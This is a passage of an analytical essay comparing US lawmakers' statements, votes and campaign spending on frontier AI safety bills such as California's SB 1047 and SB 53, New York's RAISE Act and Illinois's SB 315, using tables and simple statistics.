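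Democratic leaders used the strongest language. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for Congress to "slow down the pace of development" to avoid a possible catastrophe (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). Katherine Clark, the party's whip, called AI safety an American and global issue rather than a partisan one.

Republican leaders were divided. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me", though he wanted a light touch. Johnson conceded that Congress "may need to do something", but by September 15 he was telling reporters that the warnings were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. Roll Call reported that he also ruled out a moratorium on AI development because the United States would lose its edge over China.

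Leaders brought no binding frontier AI measure to the floor in either chamber that month. The AI-related vote Johnson had planned for the House's last week was on a bill about data centres and electricity prices. *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the House then went home early and was not due back until after the midterms. Even Jay Obernolte, the lead Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Kight and colleagues that he doubted more weeks in session would produce a law.

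In the Senate, John Kennedy and Mark Warner each asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill, and a single objection blocked each request. Warner told the Senate he had not spoken to a member of either party who thought Congress didn't need to act. Ted Cruz, who objected to Warner's bill, said he shared the safety concerns but thought the bill gave too much authority to a new board and the Commerce Department. If Warner was right, nearly every senator favoured doing something, so favouring action is weak evidence that a senator will support a particular bill.

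### Where words and actions differed

The table compares what nine legislators said with what they did, using cases from Congress and the states.

| Legislator | What the legislator said | What the legislator did |
|---|---|---|
| Hakeem Jeffries (D) | Slow the pace of AI development | Pointed to Trahan's work on a bill that does not cap or pause training |
| John Thune (R) | Guardrails on frontier models make sense | Negotiated a bill but gave no frontier bill floor time |
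| Thom Tillis (R) | AI risk is not a "hoax" | Wanted industry to regulate itself first; cast the one vote to keep the state-law moratorium |
| Rand Paul (R) | Congress should study the risks of superintelligence | Blocked Kennedy's shutdown bill |
| Ted Cruz (R) | The US is in a race with China | Led the push for the moratorium, then negotiated a federal power to block models |
| Jay Obernolte (R) | Congress should regulate AI in interstate commerce | Came up with the moratorium, then sponsored emergency powers over models |
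| Ro Khanna (D) | AI poses an extinction risk (2026) | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024; announced a bill with a temporary ban in 2026 |
| Scott Wiener (D) | SB 1047 is a "light touch" | Wrote a conditional ban on release into it |
| Alex Bores (D) | The RAISE Act sets "basic guardrails" | Sponsored a ban on risky deployment |

Tillis and Paul come closest to acknowledging a serious danger without backing a binding duty, but neither gave a warning like Jeffries's. A clearer case would be a member who predicted catastrophe and then voted against a safety requirement, but Congress has held no vote in which that could have happened.

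Examples in the other direction are easier to find, though they mostly involve sponsorship rather than votes. Cruz described AI development as an economic and ideological race, yet he co-wrote the bill on parental controls for chatbots. In Illinois, Republican leader John Curran mocked the original auditor rules in SB 315 but voted for an amended version a week later. He had complained about the quality of the audits, which was not good evidence that he opposed audits.

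Sponsors need votes from moderates, which gives them a reason to make a strict bill sound mild. Wiener, Bores and Josh Hawley all did this, though Roll Call reported that by late September Hawley was calling in a newspaper article for mandatory testing before deployment. Jeffries, whose party did not control the floor, could make a sweeping demand without finding a majority for it. Someone judging only by tone would probably conclude that Jeffries wanted much more restraint than Bores, although Bores had passed a stricter rule than anything Jeffries had voted on.

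These nine examples were hand-picked and are not a representative sample. No published study or survey appears to have linked legislators' stated views on AI risk to their votes. A researcher could survey members about AI risk before a roll call and compare their answers with their votes, but the existing votes would be poor data for this. New York's Senate vote, for instance, was 58–1, which leaves only one opponent to compare with the supporters.

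The California Assembly's 48–16 vote on SB 1047 would work better, but the sample is still small. Suppose a survey had divided the 64 members who voted into 32 who were very worried about AI and 32 who were not. Since a quarter of the 64 voted no, the share voting no would have to differ between the groups by about 21 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Separating worry about AI from party loyalty would mean comparing even smaller groups.

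### Why a costly vote is better evidence

A statement or vote is informative to the extent that people with different preferences would act differently. Suppose half the members of a chamber are committed to restraining developers and half are not. If 90% of the committed members and 80% of the others give speeches calling for safeguards, the chance that a member who gives one is committed is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53.

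The speech has raised the estimate only from 50% to 53%, because almost everyone gives one. Now suppose that voting for a strict bill would anger party leaders and attract hostile advertising. If 60% of the committed members and 10% of the others vote yes anyway, the chance that a yes voter is committed is

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86.

The penalty for voting yes deters uncommitted members more than committed ones, which makes a yes vote stronger evidence of commitment. A no vote should be read cautiously, because the penalty also deters some committed members. In this example, 40% of committed members vote no, so a member who votes no still has a 31% chance of being committed.

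Democratic legislators in California faced something like this in August 2024, when voting for SB 1047 meant opposing large technology companies and Nancy Pelosi. The 107 signers of Liccardo's letter risked less. Cancelling the recess would have taken about seven weeks of campaigning from members, a serious loss in an election year, but that would have happened only if Johnson had agreed, and he had given no sign that he would.

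### The money spent over the RAISE Act

Alex Bores faced the largest known campaign against a legislator over a frontier AI bill. He entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District in October 2025, four months after the legislature passed the RAISE Act. Leading the Future, an industry-backed network of super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), made him its first target, according to NOTUS. Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards, spent heavily to support him.

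The spending figures below come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which also names the donors to Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Public First's funding.

| Network | What it wants | Donors | Spending on Bores's race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Over $8.1 million against him |
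| Public First | Tighter regulation | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million, among others | About $15 million for him |

Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go towards elections. Both networks therefore have ties to frontier developers. Anthropic had not supported the RAISE Act when it passed, but a network linked to the company became the biggest backer of the Act's author among AI groups.

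Other counts of the spending differ. Sledge calculated from federal filings that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. WYSU (2026) reported more than $29 million, but that total includes other technology groups.

Bores lost the June 2026 congressional primary, finishing second to Micah Lasher. The evidence that the RAISE Act caused his defeat is weak. AI groups spent nearly twice as much for him as against him. Lasher was already the favourite and had the help of $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former New York mayor, according to Fortune (2026). Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted stricter rules did not have to choose Bores.

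The campaign may still have been aimed at other politicians. An expert quoted by Fortune said such spending is partly a signal to them, and a lawmaker considering a strict bill might notice the $8.1 million more than Lasher's views. But the $15 million on the other side also signals that sponsoring a safety bill can attract money as well as opposition. In *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Axios doubted that the result would scare future candidates away from pro-safety positions.

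An ordinary yes vote probably carried much less risk than sponsorship. A reported 118 other Assembly members voted for the RAISE Act, but Leading the Future chose to target Bores, who had written it. The network also launched too late to influence most of the state votes. It started in August 2025, a year after the final votes on SB 1047 and two months after those on the RAISE Act. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110–0 at the height of the fight over Bores, but OpenAI supported that bill, so members had little reason to expect an attack from a group funded by OpenAI's president.

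### Wiener's win and the November results

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's former seat in San Francisco in November. He defeated Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Pelosi, the city's most powerful Democrat, had publicly opposed SB 1047, but pushing the bill did not end Wiener's career.

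Wiener's win is weak evidence of what AI money can do, because his race does not seem to have drawn spending on the scale of the New York primary. Days before the election, Sledge wrote that AI's role in the midterms might turn out to be limited to the New York contest. Wiener also had a long record on other subjects, and voters may have chosen him for that. One author of a frontier AI bill won a race for Congress and another lost, but it is not clear that the bill decided the result in either case.

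Nationally, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a larger figure of $250 million, which includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

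Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Since that includes candidates backed by the pro-safety side, the Democratic wave explains the results better than voters' views on AI regulation do. Win rates are not conclusive either, because a network that spends mostly in safe seats will win most of its races whether or not its money changes anything. White found that the main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

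These losses could still make future votes for regulation less politically risky. White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage over Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the 2026 results weakened it. The same may be true of the AI groups. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, which campaign finance observers took as a sign that the groups knew how unpopular AI had become. A member who believes the groups have lost leverage has less to fear from voting yes, so a yes vote in 2027 may be weaker evidence of commitment than one in early 2026.

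### When speech is costly and a vote is cheap

Lawmakers can also suffer politically for what they say. Thune endorsed guardrails on September 14, the day President Trump called AI risk a hoax. Contradicting Trump was risky because Thune needs his cooperation to pass almost anything. Tillis also rejected the word "hoax", but he was retiring and had less to lose. Leading the Future's first advertisement attacked Bores's support for AI regulation generally, so his statements drew opposition as well as his bill. Public statements also create expectations. Jeffries has called for slower development, and once Democrats control the House schedule in January 2027, people can ask why a bill to do that has not reached the floor.

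Many of the recorded votes, however, required almost no sacrifice from the lawmakers who cast them, including the New York senators who backed the RAISE Act by staying silent and the Republicans who voted against the state-law moratorium once it had lost.

So a statement that hurts a lawmaker politically can be stronger evidence than a vote that doesn't. Thune's remark is probably better evidence of his views than his vote in the 99–1 roll call. But as majority leader he also decided which bills got floor time, and he did not schedule a frontier bill. Doing so against the president's wishes would have hurt him politically much more than a remark to reporters.

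## Comparing the votes by margin, strictness and industry support

Legislators took nine final floor votes on the four state bills and the US Senate amendment. The losing side's share ranged from zero to a quarter of the votes cast. The table lists the nine floor votes by date and shows the strictest duty in each text, numbered by its step on the scale of restraint.

| Final floor vote | Yes–no–not voting | Yes votes as share of seats | Losing side as share of votes cast | Strictest duty | Largest developers | Outcome |
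|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Assembly, August 2024 | 48–16–15 | 60% | 25% | Conditional ban on release (4) | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic mildly favourable | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 1047, California Senate, August 2024 | 30–9–1 | 75% | 23% | Conditional ban on release (4) | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic mildly favourable | Newsom vetoed it |
| RAISE Act, New York Senate, June 2025 | 58–1–4 | 92% | 1.7% | Conditional ban on release (4) | Anthropic critical | Hochul signed it after a deal to remove the ban |
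| RAISE Act, New York Assembly, June 2025 | 119–22–9 | 79% | 16% | Conditional ban on release (4) | Anthropic critical | Hochul signed it after a deal to remove the ban |
| Removing the state-law moratorium, US Senate, July 2025 | 99–1–0 | 99% | 1% | None | Microsoft and Meta wanted the moratorium | States stayed free to regulate |
| SB 53, California Assembly, September 2025 | 59–7–14 | 74% | 11% | Publishing and reporting (1) | Anthropic in favour; no developer listed against | Newsom signed it |
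| SB 53, California Senate, September 2025 | 29–8–3 | 73% | 22% | Publishing and reporting (1) | Anthropic in favour; no developer listed against | Newsom signed it |
| SB 315, Illinois Senate, May 2026 | 52–5–2 | 88% | 9% | Outside audits (2) | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour | Pritzker signed it |
| SB 315, Illinois House, May 2026 | 110–0–8 | 93% | 0% | Outside audits (2) | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour | Pritzker signed it |

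California's Assembly had one vacant seat in August 2024, which the shares count as a seat without a yes vote.

### Two measures of the same margin

SB 53's Assembly vote shows how far the two percentages can differ. Of the 80 members, 59 (74%) voted for the bill and 21 (26%) did not, but only seven of the 66 who voted (11%) were against it. The 14 members who did not vote account for the difference. Opposition across the whole chamber was between 9%, if none of those 14 opposed the bill, and 26%, if all of them did.

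The two measures can also rank votes differently. The RAISE Act won a larger share of seats in New York's Assembly than SB 53 did in California's, but it had a larger losing side because far fewer New York members missed the vote. For California, the share of seats deserves more weight, since not voting there had the same effect as voting no, and most of the members without a recorded vote were at work that day.

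Two votes on SB 53 by the same committee are an even clearer example. In July 2025, the Assembly privacy committee approved a version with audits by 10–0, with five members not voting. In September, it approved a narrower version without audits by 12–1, with two not voting (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Assembly Committee Rollcalls*, 2025). Support rose from 67% to 80% of the committee but fell from 100% to 92% of votes cast.

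### Why NOMINATE leaves out lopsided votes

Political scientists often estimate legislators' positions with NOMINATE, a family of statistical programs that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. The programs look for the arrangement of members and cutpoints that best explains a large set of roll calls. They leave out any roll call in which the minority cast less than 2.5% of the votes.

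A unanimous vote can't help with this task because it fits every arrangement of the members equally well. If everyone votes yes, the program can put the cutpoint far below all the members, which makes every yes nearly certain wherever they stand.

A vote with one dissenter is only slightly more informative than a unanimous vote, because it puts few pairs of members on opposite sides. SB 1047's Assembly vote separated 48 × 16 = 768 of the 2,016 possible pairs, or 38%. The RAISE Act's Senate vote separated 58 of 1,711, or 3%, and each of those pairs included the dissenter, Jeremy Cooney. If he voted no for a reason unrelated to how strict the bill was, we learn nothing from the vote about senators' positions on restraint.

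Three of the nine votes fall below the 2.5% cutoff: the Illinois House's 110–0, the US Senate's 99–1 and the New York Senate's 58–1. One more no vote would have put the New York Senate above the cutoff, and two more would have put the US Senate above it.

The cutoff is a rough screen because a single no vote is always enough to meet it when 40 or fewer members vote. For example, it would keep SB 1047's first Senate vote, 32–1, because one dissenter among 33 voters is 3%. The six votes above the cutoff are also too few to rank members by their support for restraint. A widely used version of NOMINATE excludes members with fewer than 20 usable votes, and no state legislator has had anywhere near that many on frontier AI.

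NOMINATE measures how members differ, not how much regulation they all want, so a lopsided vote can still be evidence of lawmakers' willingness to restrain AI. All 110 members who voted in the Illinois House chose a bill with audits over what they expected if it failed, though the vote doesn't show which of them would have supported a stricter one.

### Four explanations for the margins

Strictness, company support, party control and date could each explain why some bills passed more easily than others. This comparison excludes the US Senate vote because the measure imposed no duty on developers and its supporters had conceded before the roll call. The next table combines the votes from both chambers for each of the four state bills and lists the most opposed bill first.

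| Bill | Losing side as share of votes cast | Strictest step | Developers' positions | Democratic share of seats | Final votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 24% | 4 | Three against | 78% | August 2024 |
| SB 53 | 15% | 1 | One in favour | 75% | September 2025 |
| RAISE Act | 12% | 4 | None in favour | 68% | June 2025 |
| SB 315 | 3% | 2 | Two in favour | 67% | May 2026 |

Strictness alone does not explain the margins. SB 53 was the least strict of the four bills, but Illinois passed a stricter one with less opposition in both chambers, and so did New York when its chambers are combined. Of the six possible pairs of bills, one is a tie because SB 1047 and the RAISE Act rank as equally strict. The stricter bill drew more opposition in three of the other five pairs, so strictness predicts opposition about as well as guessing.

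The scale may be too crude to test strictness fairly. It rates SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as equally strict, but SB 1047 went further in several ways. It would have required audits and a shutdown mechanism, and according to CalMatters' *SB 1047*, companies that rent out computing power would have had to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model. If SB 1047 counts as the stricter bill, strictness is right for four of the six pairs.

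Company support matches the vote margins better, ordering five of the six pairs of bills correctly. California's SB 1047 had the most opposition from developers and in the legislature, and Illinois's SB 315 had the least of both. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but later backed SB 315, and MultiState noted a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate, evidently OpenAI. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said of the Illinois law that "this kind of enforceable accountability matters more than ever", the Daily Herald reported.

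Company support correctly predicts the order of the margins except for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and New York's voting procedure may explain that exception. The New York Senate counted silent members as yes votes, which shrank the losing side. In the lower-chamber votes alone, the losing side falls from 25% for SB 1047 to 16% for the RAISE Act, 11% for SB 53 and zero for SB 315, which is the order company support would predict. Strictness also predicts the lower-chamber results better, with Illinois as the only exception.

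But that is also the order in which the chambers voted. Developers became more favourable with each bill, so date and company support predict the same result for all six pairs. Legislators may have followed the companies, or both may have responded to more capable models and growing public concern. Legislators working on later bills also had a tested template to copy. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as using "the same core regulatory template", so by 2026 a yes vote in Illinois meant joining two other states rather than going first.

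Party control can't explain the differences, because Democrats controlled all four legislatures. In every pair of legislatures, the one with the larger Democratic majority had more opposition, and California, the most Democratic of the four, had the most.

The legislative calendar also doesn't explain why some margins were wider than others. SB 1047 was among hundreds of bills that California lawmakers were voting on in the final week of session, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. The other three bills also passed in the last days or weeks of their sessions, so the rush may have raised all the margins.

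### Why these cases cannot separate the causes

A simple model of the margins would be

margin = a + b₁(strictness) + b₂(company support) + b₃(party) + b₄(date).

It has five unknown numbers, and the four state bills supply only four equations, so infinitely many combinations fit perfectly. One combination attributes the whole effect to the developers, and another attributes it all to the passage of time. Even if the US Senate vote were comparable, adding it would at best give one exact solution and leave no data to test it.

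Legislators cast 573 yes or no votes on the four bills, but counting those votes individually still leaves only four levels of strictness and four sets of company positions to compare. Everyone voting on SB 315, for example, faced the same audit requirement and the same developer support. Individual votes can help explain why members disagreed about a single bill.

With so few cases, a good fit can also be a coincidence. Four bills can be ranked in 24 ways, so an irrelevant factor has a 1 in 12 chance of matching the order of opposition perfectly, either forwards or backwards. Someone who tried ten unrelated factors would have a 58% chance of finding at least one match. The Democratic share of seats matches perfectly backwards, but four bills are too few to conclude that electing more Republicans makes AI regulation easier to pass.

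Differences between chambers are another reason for caution in comparing margins. New York's two chambers voted on identical text on the same day, yet the losing side's share of the vote was 14 percentage points larger in the Assembly. The bill's strictness and the companies' positions were the same for both votes, so something else must account for the gap. It is much wider than the three-point difference between SB 53 and the RAISE Act in the combined figures.

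The four bills are also unusual because all of them reached the floor and passed. MultiState tracks thousands of state AI bills and counts only a handful each session that deal with catastrophic harms. A strict bill that died in committee because developers opposed it would be strong evidence of company influence, but it would have no floor margin to compare.

### Party patterns in the states and in Congress

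Breaking down the state votes by party gives a clearer result. Where the record does not list members' votes, the table shows the minimum the totals allow. The New York Senate figures are inferred from another vote that day.

| Vote | Democrats voting yes | Republicans voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Assembly | 46 of 62 (74%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| SB 53, California Assembly | 55 of 60 (92%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
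| RAISE Act, New York Senate | 37 of 41 (90%) | 21 of 22 (95%) |
| RAISE Act, New York Assembly | At least 72 of 103 (70%) | At least 16 of 47 (34%) |
| SB 315, Illinois Senate | At least 33 of 40 (83%) | At least 12 of 19 (63%) |
| SB 315, Illinois House | At least 70 of 78 (90%) | At least 32 of 40 (80%) |

SB 315 passed Illinois's House by a wider margin than SB 53 passed California's Assembly, mostly because a larger share of Republicans voted for it. Democrats in the two chambers supported the bills at similar rates. If 80% of the California Republicans had also voted yes, SB 53 would have received 71 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, or 89%, close to the 93% in Illinois.

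Sponsorship may be part of the answer. LegiScan lists only Democratic sponsors for SB 1047 and SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), the text of the RAISE Act, names two Republicans among its 13 Senate sponsors. SB 315 eventually had 11 Republican sponsors across both chambers, according to LegiScan. Republicans who helped shape a bill had more reason to vote for it. But only one of SB 315's 11 Republican sponsors had signed on before the Senate voted, so the count partly reflects the bill's success.

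California's Republicans were also divided on SB 53. When the privacy committee approved the final text in September, Diane Dixon voted yes, Alexandra Macedo voted no, and Carl DeMaio and Joe Patterson did not vote. Reporting rules have some support elsewhere on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

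Vote margins can make Congress look much more partisan than state legislatures because, in a party-line vote, the size of the losing side depends on how many seats the minority party holds. The House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 29–24 to keep the moratorium in 2025 and 28–24 for the KIDS Act in 2026, so the losing side had about 45% of the vote each time. No state bill had a losing side above 25%. But California's Senate had so few Republicans that a perfect party split, with everyone voting, would have produced a losing side of only about 23% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. The actual figures were 23% for SB 1047 and 22% for SB 53. California's Senate may therefore have been almost as divided by party as the House committee.

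If legislators in New York and Illinois had voted along party lines, about a third of each chamber would have voted no, far more than actually did. The clearest difference is therefore between those two states and Congress, with California somewhere in between. The questions also differed, since both House committee votes involved overriding state laws, whereas the state bills put duties on developers. A frontier AI bill that neither overrode state laws nor required anything of companies passed a House committee 29–0.

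Republicans in Congress also had more reason than those in Illinois to follow Trump, who opposed state AI laws and needed votes in Congress for the package containing the moratorium. Most Illinois Republicans voted for audits anyway. Congress has held no recorded floor vote on audits, so we don't know how many Republicans there would do the same.
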